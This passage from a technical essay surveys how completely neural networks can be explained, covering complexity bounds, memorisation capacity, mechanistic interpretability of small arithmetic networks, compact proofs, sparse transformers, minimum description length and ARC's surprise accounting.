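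Even then, the inequality requires little explanation for any single answer. The complexity of an output never exceeds its length by more than a constant, because a program can contain the output and print it. If a chatbot writes 500 words, the inequality can't require more than about 500 words of explanation, which take two minutes to read. Suzuki and Wang allow a separate explanation for each input and correctly observe that one explanation for all inputs must be at least as long as any of these, up to a constant. But if no answer is longer than 500 words, the minimum for the entire model is still only about 500 words.

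The requirement grows if the inequality covers many answers at once. A million questions can form one long input, and their correct answers one long output. If the model answers each question separately, the log-losses add up, but the explanation counts only once in the sum.

Suppose that a network has memorised a directory of a million names, each with a random seven-digit number (Suzuki and Wang don't work through an example of this kind). Each number contains log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3 bits, and random numbers don't compress. If the network always gives the right number, its log-loss is zero, and a complete explanation needs about 23 million bits. Written out, the numbers take seven million digits, a hundred times the record for reciting pi from memory. A network that has learned only the first three digits of each number needs a shorter explanation because it makes worse predictions.

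| What the network has memorised | Total log-loss | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All seven digits | 0 | 23.3 million bits |
| The first three digits | 13.3 million bits | 10.0 million bits |
| Nothing | 23.3 million bits | close to 0 |

This example shows that some networks have no short, complete explanation, at least for a reader who starts without the directory. It doesn't show how many real networks are like that. Suzuki and Wang admit that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic environment, and that a short program that wrote good text would remove the problem. Their evidence that no such program exists is that computers wrote poor text until very large models came along. This isn't a proof, but it fits Lillicrap and Kording's point that a network has to store many unrelated facts about the world.

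They advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is probably right in practice for large language models, because such models can recall so many separate facts. The authors make an exception for applications where people can accept a less accurate model, since a simple surrogate with a complete explanation could then replace the original.

### What the reader already knows

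In the directory example, one sentence can still completely describe the network's behaviour to a reader who owns the directory: "It looks the name up in this directory and gives the number."

The inequality still holds in this case because one of its small terms is a constant that includes the interpreter's length. Suzuki and Wang fix the interpreter before anyone chooses a model. An interpreter that can decode "this directory" must contain the directory, so it is at least 23 million bits long. Subtracting a constant that large from the right-hand side leaves no information that the explanation must supply. The constant can therefore cancel the entire requirement for any one model, although it seems harmless in the mathematics because it stays the same however large the models become.

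The minimum therefore applies to the explanation together with everything the reader already knows or can look up, which is a great deal. If a network has memorised the capital of every country, "it names the capital" is a complete explanation for anyone with an atlas. If the network gets three capitals wrong, the explanation must also list those three errors, much like the list of wrong dots in Dennett's bar code. The explanation has to spell out whatever the network has learned that the reader doesn't know and can't look up, including its mistakes.

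The length of a sentence that refers to a directory or a file doesn't show how much it explains, because that depends on what a person can do with the directory or file. If length were the only test, every network would be easy to explain, since "It computes whatever the weights in this file compute" is one sentence and is complete for anyone who has the file. But that sentence explains nothing, because a person with the file can only run the network and see what happens. The sentence about the directory does explain something, because a person with the directory can find any number in seconds and can see that changing one entry would change one answer and leave the others alone.

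### How much arbitrary information networks store

Real networks have room for large directories. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens (the words or pieces of words that the models process). Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can only memorise them, and the researchers know exactly how many bits they contain. The researchers calculated how many bits someone encoding the sequences would save by using a trained model. This calculation uses the same link between probability and message length as the proof of the inequality.

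With more data, the saving rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models with 16-bit numbers. The average was 3.83 bits with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased the storage by less than a tenth. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, slightly more than the directory of a million numbers contains.

If a model with 7 billion weights stored information at the same rate, it could hold about 25 billion bits of arbitrary facts. Written as prose, they would take 32 years to read instead of 142. This extrapolates from a model about a thousand times smaller, with 6.86 million weights, and other experiments give different rates. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) mentions an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for models that learned invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports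 0.78 bits per weight for a different family of transformers that had to memorise random labels, which would reduce the reading time to 7 years.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a memorization capacity of 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. This is a lower limit, partly because the measure excludes sequences the adapter has only partly learned.

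These rates don't measure the complexity of an ordinary language model, because ordinary text, unlike random data, has patterns. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With more data, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. A general pattern may have a short description, like a rule of addition, or a very long one, and experiments with random data can't show which kind a model has learned.

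### Describing a network and following it

So far, length has meant the number of bits needed to write down a network's behaviour. Some interpretability researchers think this length doesn't matter. They argue that someone who wants to know how cars work needs to learn about combustion, and that an exact parts list for one car would not help much, whatever its length. Others, who have written formal proofs about how models behave, reply that length does matter, but that we should measure the *trace* of the computation instead of the list of weights. The trace is every step the network carries out on every example in its training data. On this view, understanding a network means replacing its trace with something much shorter.

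The trace is far longer than the weights. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At one multiplication per weight per token, a single pass through the data takes about 10^23 multiplications.

The small network f, whose output levels off at 2, shows why the trace might be the better measure. Someone could try to establish that the output never exceeds 2 by testing one input after another, but they would never finish. They could instead observe that the second neuron starts to rise just as the output reaches 2 and cancels any further increase. Although the weights of f were already short, this single observation is an explanation because it replaces an endless series of calculations.

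A description can be long and still be easy to follow. The directory network needs 23 million bits, but a person with an alphabetical copy can check any one answer in under a minute. Conversely, a training recipe may be short for someone who already has the data, but following it means doing all the training. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count this work, because it measures a program's length, not its running time. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation of their result. They point out that current models reuse the same weights many times, and suggest looking for limits on explanation in tasks where any correct method needs many steps.

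## Small networks that have been restated almost exactly

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, hoped to turn trained networks into code that people could understand, much as a decompiler recovers source code from a finished program. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. In an online discussion of this idea, a reader asked whether "faithful" meant matching the network on every input or only being right about the important elements. The reader doubted that an exact match was possible, since networks work with continuous quantities and readable code works in discrete steps.

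A member of OpenAI's Clarity team, who had discussed the answer with Olah, replied that the team wanted "effectively identical IO", meaning inputs and outputs. The readable version should be able to replace the network with no loss of final accuracy. Exact agreement is nearly impossible because computers round numbers, so the team would allow itself to round weights and delete any that didn't affect accuracy. It was not interested in readable approximations of the network. It did not see continuous quantities as an obstacle, because people already understand many numerical algorithms.

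Two networks can be equally accurate without giving effectively identical outputs. Two image classifiers that are each right 90% of the time could make entirely different mistakes and so disagree on 20% of pictures. When networks are almost never wrong, equal accuracy does imply nearly identical output, because two networks that are each right 99.9% of the time can disagree on at most 0.2% of inputs. Researchers have come closest to the Clarity team's standard with such networks, which do arithmetic or some other exact task.

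### Addition on a circle

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that combine layers of ordinary neurons with attention, which moves information between positions in a text. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

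One sentence describes this behaviour: the network adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. The hard part was finding out how roughly 226,000 weights produce it. Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The same method works on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees and 12 o'clock is at 0. To add 10 and 5:

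1. Replace each number with the cosine and sine of its angle. For 10, angle A is 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. For 5, angle B is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5.
2. Combine them with two trigonometric identities:
   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = −0.43 + 0.43 = 0
   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1
3. Give every possible answer, at angle C, the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, which equals cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for 3 o'clock, 0.87 for 2 and 4 o'clock, and −1 for 9 o'clock.

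The highest-scoring answer is 3, which is correct. The procedure never subtracts 12, because going past the top of the circle has the same effect.

The network's first set of weights turns each number into cosines and sines, the attention and neuron layers combine them, and the last weights compute the scores. If the 113 numbers were placed in order around a single circle, neighbours would be only 3.2 degrees apart, and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network separates them better by using five circles at once, on which moving up by one number means turning by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of these 3.2-degree steps. Any one circle can still confuse two answers. On the first, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one step short of a full turn. But if the five circles count equally, that answer scores only 1.4 in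 total, while the correct one scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the cosines and sines for the five circles from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than random guessing, while keeping only those components halved its loss. They also replaced the network's output scores with a sum of five cosine waves. The sum has a *fraction of variance explained* (FVE) of 95%, where always guessing the average gets 0% and exact recovery gets 100%. This replacement reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.47 × 10⁻⁷.

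The formula therefore passes the Clarity team's test, since using it in place of the network doesn't hurt performance. But it performs better than the network, so it can't be an exact restatement. It describes a slightly cleaner version of the trained network. The remaining 5% of the variance is part of what the trained network computes, even if it doesn't help with addition. The account of the individual neurons is also inexact. A simple formula in one frequency captures more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and fits the other 79 less well.

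### How the neurons combine the angles

The second step in the clock example multiplies cosines and sines, which a ReLU neuron can't do directly. Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the neuron layer, but not how the layer computes one from the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains that computation for a closely related family of networks, which add modulo 59 and always attend equally to the two inputs.

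Zhong and colleagues had shown in 2023 that such networks use a variant they called the "pizza" algorithm. The network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and its direction is halfway between the two angles, so the neurons only need to double that angle to get the sum. For 10 and 5 on the clock, at 300° and 150°, the midpoint lies in the direction 225°. Doubling that gives 450°, a full turn plus 90°, which is 3 o'clock again.

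Eight neurons are enough to show how they can do this. Suppose the neurons point in eight directions, 45° apart, and each outputs how far the midpoint extends in its direction, or 0 if the midpoint lies behind it. The midpoint of 10 and 5 is 0.26 from the centre, at 225°. The neuron at 225° therefore outputs 0.26, those at 180° and 270° output 0.18 each, and the rest output 0. Each neuron's output weights then push the result towards twice that neuron's angle, which is 90° for the neuron at 225°, 0° for the one at 180° and 180° for the one at 270°. The pushes towards 0° and 180° are equal, so they cancel and the result points to 90°.

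With only eight neurons, the strength of the result varies by up to a quarter with the direction of the midpoint. More neurons smooth this out, and the sum over neurons approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(s − φ)] · cos(C − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − C)

Here s is the direction of the midpoint, C is the angle of a possible answer, and φ runs once around the circle of neuron directions. Since 2s = A + B, the right-hand side is the clock score, apart from a constant. Yip and colleagues describe each neuron as one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. In the network they examined most closely, each neuron's output angle was almost exactly twice its input angle, and the angles were spread fairly evenly. For the four main frequencies, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%.

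The pizza algorithm has a weakness when two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, like 10 and 4 on a clock, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The pizza formula explained only 86% of the variance in the network's output scores, while the clock formula, which the network was not thought to use, explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, at twice the main one. It adds to the correct answer's score just where the midpoint is close to the centre. An earlier analyst could easily have dismissed that weak signal as noise, which is a reason for caution about the 5% that Nanda's formula leaves out.

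The account doesn't fit every network either. In 100 of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, every neuron had the expected match between input and output frequencies. Within those 100, all the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. Someone who claims to understand a network should be able to use that understanding to prove how often the network is right. That person writes a program that reads the weights and calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs. The record of the program's steps is the proof, so a quick program gives a short proof. Without understanding the network, anyone can prove a bound of 0% immediately, or find the exact accuracy by running the network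 on every input, which takes very long. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound in few steps.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the researchers tried 102 ways of writing the proof. The explanation in words is that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, so 31 gets more than three times as much weight as 30.

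| What the proof relies on | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Success on simpler lists implies success on the rest | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also, attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also, only the main patterns in some of the weights matter | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

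The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy that can be proved by less than five percentage points. The later simplifications lower it far more, although each is nearly true of the network. In the attention scores, for example, the tendency to favor larger numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern.

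Gross and colleagues attribute the failure of short proofs to small errors with no visible structure. A hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that ignores the signs has to allow for 100. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. A short description of what a network does may therefore be correct even if nobody can give a short proof that the rest of the network doesn't interfere.

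The addition networks have the same problem. Yip and colleagues could prove only that the neurons' sum differed from the integral by at most 48% to 70%, although the actual difference was at most 5%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that errors are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the network that finds the largest number, this assumption gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds, but without the certainty of a proof. ARC has a method for scoring explanations that rely on this assumption, which it calls surprise accounting.

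Later work has not removed the obstacle. People have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) names as the main difficulty in applying them to larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies to pretrained transformers, but its guarantees about an internal mechanism hold only for small changes around one input.

### Comparing rival explanations of the same network

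Proofs are also useful when researchers disagree about how a network works. One such dispute concerned networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as one of the 120. The network takes two rearrangements as input and must output the equivalent one.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same networks and concluded that each neuron sorts rearrangements into groups. In their account, a typical neuron helps test whether the combined rearrangement moves a particular object to a particular place.

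Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The network learns a small set of vectors, and each matrix only reorders them. In the most common case there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. This also explains why networks in the earlier work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

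To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the correct answer scores above the next-highest answer. It then calculates a limit on how far the real network can depart from the idealised one. Wherever the margin is greater than that limit, the real network must also be right. The program doesn't assume the explanation is true, so a false explanation can't produce a false guarantee.

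Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks. The grouping account gave a bound of 0% for all of them. The new account gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for most of the rest. For those 45, computing the bound took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not have the structure they had described. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs. Among the 55 networks without such deviations, the average bound was 91.7%.

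The grouping account is true despite these results, though far from complete. All the networks sort rearrangements in the way Stander and colleagues observed, but many different sets of weights would fit that description, including some that give wrong answers. A proof has to cover the worst case that an explanation leaves open, so an incomplete explanation greatly weakens what can be guaranteed. Experiments were less good at revealing this incompleteness. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used as evidence, on a network for which the grouping account could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

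### Building networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to train networks with less to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

They then chose 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or part of the network, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

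The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. This describes the circuit almost completely, but it covers little of the surrounding model. Even the circuit's four main components have 41 connections, and this task uses 9 of them.

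Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and found that the full model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make it fail by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. The dilution effect also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted both kinds of failure, which is stronger evidence for it than a good match on familiar inputs.

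A circuit can be made as accurate as one likes by including more connections, so Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes at a fixed target accuracy. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce readable versions of the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which is not the case in ordinary models.

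The closest thing so far to Olah's decompiler works on small networks whose weights were written directly by language models rather than learned through training. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an attempt to reverse that process. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then separately translated the weights into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translations also showed that the network's moves don't depend on the bricks.

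This restatement meets the standard of effectively identical inputs and outputs, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) likens such work to reading a program. This network contained a program to find because a language model had designed it and given it sparse, orderly weights, but training doesn't guarantee that a network will contain one.

### What made these networks explainable

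Most of these networks do one exact task, and mathematicians had worked out the relevant theory long before. Nobody designed the addition network to use trigonometry, but once Nanda and colleagues noticed repeating waves in its weights, they could apply the existing theory of waves. If the network had used a method that no mathematician had studied, they would also have had to invent the concepts to describe it.

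The tasks also require almost no arbitrary facts. All 12,769 answers in the addition table follow from one rule, unlike the random numbers in the memorised directory. But the addition network began by memorising. Early in training it got its training pairs right and most others wrong, and a complete explanation of it then would probably have had to describe its behaviour pair by pair. The circuit for adding angles then grew gradually, and the training procedure, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised answers. The same network can therefore go from having no known short explanation to having one, without any change in its size or task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats this as the setting in which researchers have most fully tracked a mechanism as it forms.

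The models trained on Python code are an exception, because code contains many unrelated facts. Gao and colleagues kept those facts out of their explanations by choosing narrow tasks.

The accounts divide the work between words and mathematics in different proportions:

| Network | In words | In formulas or numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Put both numbers on circles, add the angles, choose the answer at the resulting angle | The identities, the five frequencies and their strengths |
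| Largest of four numbers | Attend more to larger numbers and copy them | How fast attention grows, and the size of the errors |
| Combined rearrangements | Each neuron compares a pair of vectors that the matrices swap around | The vectors, the matrices and the sum over all pairs |
| Closing quotation mark | Find the opening mark and copy its type | Nine connection weights |

A reader can learn from the words what each part is for, and can make predictions such as the failure on long lists. But it takes a calculation to show why five circles suffice where one would fail, or to find how large an error the neurons make when they double an angle. People can still understand an explanation that includes the formulas if they know some trigonometry or, for the rearrangements, a good deal of algebra.

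The words and formulas do not cover the 5% of variance in the addition network's scores, the 79 neurons that fit the pattern less well, or the small errors that spoil the proofs. The list of weights is still the only exact description anyone has of these.

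## How a series of explanations can approach a model

An explanation's *residual* is the part of the target it doesn't account for, such as those 79 neurons. Someone who finds the residual too large can write a series of longer explanations, each covering more of it. Such a series can come very close to the model by one measure while making no progress by another, and at some point the extra length may stop explaining anything.

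### Three ways to converge

Let b(x) be the network's output for input x, and let e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on be explanations of increasing length. The error of eₙ on input x is the distance between eₙ(x) and b(x). The series converges

- *on average* if the mean error, with each input weighted by how often it occurs, shrinks to 0;
- *on the worst input* if the largest error on any input shrinks to 0;
- *on a chosen class of inputs* if the largest error within that class shrinks to 0, whatever happens outside it.

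If a series' error on the worst input shrinks to zero, the series also converges in the other two ways, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and explanation n is wrong by 1 on a stretch of length 1/n and right everywhere else. The average error is 0.01 for the hundredth explanation and 0.000001 for the millionth, but the largest error is 1 for every explanation.

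### A network with ten exceptions

Suppose a network reads ten bits and outputs 1 or 0. On all but ten of the 1,024 possible inputs, it outputs the *parity* of the first, fourth, fifth and ninth bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. It gives the opposite answer on the eight inputs that begin with 1101001, and on 0010110100 and 0111000011.

A table of all the outputs takes 1,024 bits. The parity rule takes 10 bits, one for each position, to record whether that position counts. There are about 2^78 ways to choose ten exceptions from 1,024 inputs, so listing them takes about 78 bits. The rule and the list together take about 88 bits.

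The eight similar exceptions allow a shorter description. A pattern says of each position that it must be 0, must be 1 or can be either, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible patterns, and naming one takes about 16 bits. The last two exceptions take 19 bits, which brings the total to 45. (These figures leave out the few bits needed to say how many exceptions there are, and they assume that the reader knows what parity is.)

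| What the explanation states | Length in bits | Bits still needed to complete the table | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,024 | 50% | 1 |
| The parity rule | 10 | 78 | 1.0% | 1 |
| The rule and the pattern | 26 | 19 | 0.2% | 1 |
| The rule, the pattern and the last two exceptions | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average error falls quickly, but the largest error doesn't change until the explanation includes the last exception. The parity rule is already complete for someone who only uses inputs that begin with 10, because no exception begins that way. The averages assume that all inputs are equally common. If a third of the inputs people sent were 0010110100, the 26-bit explanation would be wrong at least a third of the time.

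The pattern brings the explanation closer to the model. It also implies that changing the seventh bit of 1101001000 from 1 to 0 would change the output, which a reader could not learn from the parity rule because that rule ignores the seventh bit. If the ten exceptions had nothing in common, stating eight of them would reduce the average error by the same amount as the pattern, but would take about 65 bits instead of 16. The series would still converge, but after the first 10 bits it would only list exceptions, each describing a single input.

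### Regularity and noise

Statisticians face the same choice when they decide how closely a formula should follow their data. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a table that records the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. A short description of the table states Newton's law, then the heights, then the small differences between the measured times and the times that the law predicts. The *minimum description length* principle recommends the hypothesis H that minimises

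L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when the reader already has the hypothesis. A formula that is too simple leaves large differences to record. One that is too complicated can pass exactly through every point, but it costs more bits than it saves and usually predicts new points badly.

In the ten-bit example, L(H) is the second column of the table and L(D | H) is the third. Their sum falls from 1,024 to 88 and then to 45, where it stays. By this principle, it is therefore better to include the pattern in the explanation, but the last two exceptions can go in either the explanation or the leftover data.

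These lengths depend on the code. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long in one code and short in another. In a code with no way to write "begins with 1101001", the eight similar exceptions would take 65 bits and look as random as any others. The problem is worse for large networks. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that someone has to choose how precisely to round a network's weights in order to write them down, and that this choice affects the result. The paper favors a code that never states the weights explicitly. Such a code helps with compression, but an explanation has to state its hypothesis, so the shortest code for the data may contain nothing for a person to read.

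In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate regularity from noise that doesn't depend on a particular list of hypotheses. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out its consequences. An explanation of some data x narrows the possibilities to a set S that contains x. The parity rule with ten unspecified exceptions, for example, leaves about 2^78 possible tables. The *structure function* of x is

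h(α) = the smallest log₂ |S| among all sets S that contain x and have Kolmogorov complexity at most α

where |S| is the number of possibilities in S. So h(α) is the number of bits that remain unspecified after the best explanation of α bits.

As long as there are regularities left to describe, each extra bit of explanation shortens the remainder by more than one bit. In the example, the first 10 bits shorten it by 946 bits and the next 16 by 59. After that, 19 more bits shorten it by 19. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the simplest model at which this one-for-one exchange begins the *minimal sufficient statistic*. By their definition, it contains all the meaningful information in the data, and anything a more complex model adds only describes noise. If the ten exceptions have nothing in common, the exchange begins after 10 bits instead of 26.

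Those turning points assume that every explanation names a particular rule. Kolmogorov's definition also allows vaguer explanations, such as "some parity rule, reversed on all inputs that fit some pattern and on two others". For a reader who has the concepts, this takes almost no bits to state and leaves about 2^45 tables, so the total is again 45 bits. By the strict definition, the choice of the first, fourth, fifth and ninth bits is therefore noise. Similarly, Vereshchagin and Vitányi count the laws of gravity as meaningful information about a series of astronomical observations and the particular parameters as accidental. The theory separates the general from the particular, but particulars can matter too. A user of the network probably wants to know which bits it relies on before anything else.

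Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that the structure function can have any shape that its definition permits. For some data, every model below a certain complexity fits poorly, but a slightly more complex one fits perfectly. A good explanation may therefore exist even if a series makes slow progress at first. We also can't measure how much better the explanations could get, because no program can approximate how well the best model of a given complexity fits.

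In practice, researchers use substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, used the output size of standard compression methods and obtained good results at removing noise from data.

### Adding to an explanation without waste

Writing a short explanation and extending it later may produce a longer text than planning the full version from the start. Suppose the ten exceptions are random, and the author lists any eight of them first and adds the other two later. The two lists take 65 and 19 bits, 84 in total, while a single list of all ten takes 78. The extra bits record which exceptions came first, which the reader doesn't need to know. The author can avoid them by agreeing with the reader to list the exceptions in numerical order.

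A series of descriptions can't always avoid waste. *Successive Refinement of Information* (Equitz and Cover, 1991) considers a sender who has to describe a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With one bit, the best description says whether the number is positive or negative. With two bits, the best description divides the line into four intervals, with cuts at 0 and about ±0.98. It keeps the cut at 0, so it extends the one-bit description. With three bits, the best eight intervals have cuts at 0 and about ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. None of these cuts is at ±0.98, so adding a bit to the best two-bit description can't produce the best three-bit one. To send the best three-bit description, the sender has to know in advance that three bits will be available.

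Equitz and Cover proved exactly when refinement is possible without waste. Write X for the data, X₁ for the coarse description and X₂ for the fine one. The condition is that the best descriptions form a *Markov chain*

X → X₂ → X₁

This means that someone with the fine description could produce the coarse one without looking at the data again. The result applies to long blocks of independent symbols. A source that follows a bell curve meets the condition if the measure is squared error, and any source with finitely many symbols meets it if the measure is the share of symbols that are wrong. But a source with the values 1, 2 and 3 can fail the condition if 2 is rare and the measure is absolute error.

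*Exponential Strong Converse for Successive Refinement with Causal Decoder Side Information* (2019) reports that Koshelev studied the problem in parallel and that Rimoldi later worked out which combinations of length and error a two-stage description can achieve in general. *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017) reports that refinement without waste is always possible for independent symbols from a finite alphabet when error is measured by log-loss, as Suzuki and Wang do.

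A trained network is a single object, not a long run of independent symbols, so these theorems apply to it only by analogy. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the trade-off between length and error can differ greatly from one individual object to the next, and that averaging removes much of this variation.

Equitz and Cover also count only bits, and assume that seeing the coarse version first doesn't put the receiver at a disadvantage, but human readers may have to unlearn that version. For the network f, whose output is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 2 at x = 1.5 and then stays flat, the best-fitting straight line between 0 and 2 is 1.375x − 0.375. A reader who started with this line has to discard it, because the slope 1.375 isn't in the exact description. A reader who started with "between 0.5 and 1.5, the output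 is 2x − 1" can keep that sentence and add the other two parts. True statements about part of the behaviour are therefore a better start for a series than a false statement that is roughly right everywhere, even if the false statement has a smaller average error.

### Surprise accounting

ARC's method for scoring explanations also adds two lengths. It treats an explanation as a way of making some fact about a network less surprising:

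total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices that the explanation had to get right, and the second measures how unlikely the fact would still be by chance. They correspond to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound, but they can be added because both are in bits. The explanation doesn't have to prove anything. For instance, to estimate how often 0 occurs among the digits of π, ARC would treat the digits as random and answer one in ten.

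ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

1. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.
2. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The total is 107.25.
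3. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half of the same shape, and the NOT gates in one half predict those in the other. Stating this costs another 15 bits. The two halves now seem slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. The total is 107.17.
4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits and removes all the remaining surprise, so the total is 23.

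The third stage takes 15 bits to state and saves 15.08, so it barely improves the score by itself, but the fourth stage would not work without it. Anyone who extends an explanation only while the score clearly improves would stop at 107 bits and miss an explanation of 23 bits. The same could happen in a search for explanations of a large network, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

The final explanation of the circuit fits in one sentence: the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, and the last gate outputs TRUE if either half does. ARC doesn't require an explanation that short, because it aims to check that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, and a program can do that. ARC proposes to start from a general mathematical explanation with many adjustable numbers and tune them by the same kind of repeated correction that trains the network.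 If an explanation with a million numbers had the lowest total surprise, ARC would use it, whether or not anyone could read it. ARC accepts a lookup table as the explanation when a network has memorised facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

This is reasonable for an automatic check, but it means that a low score shows only that the explanation has captured whatever structure makes the fact unsurprising, not that a person would understand the explanation.

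### Series that researchers have measured

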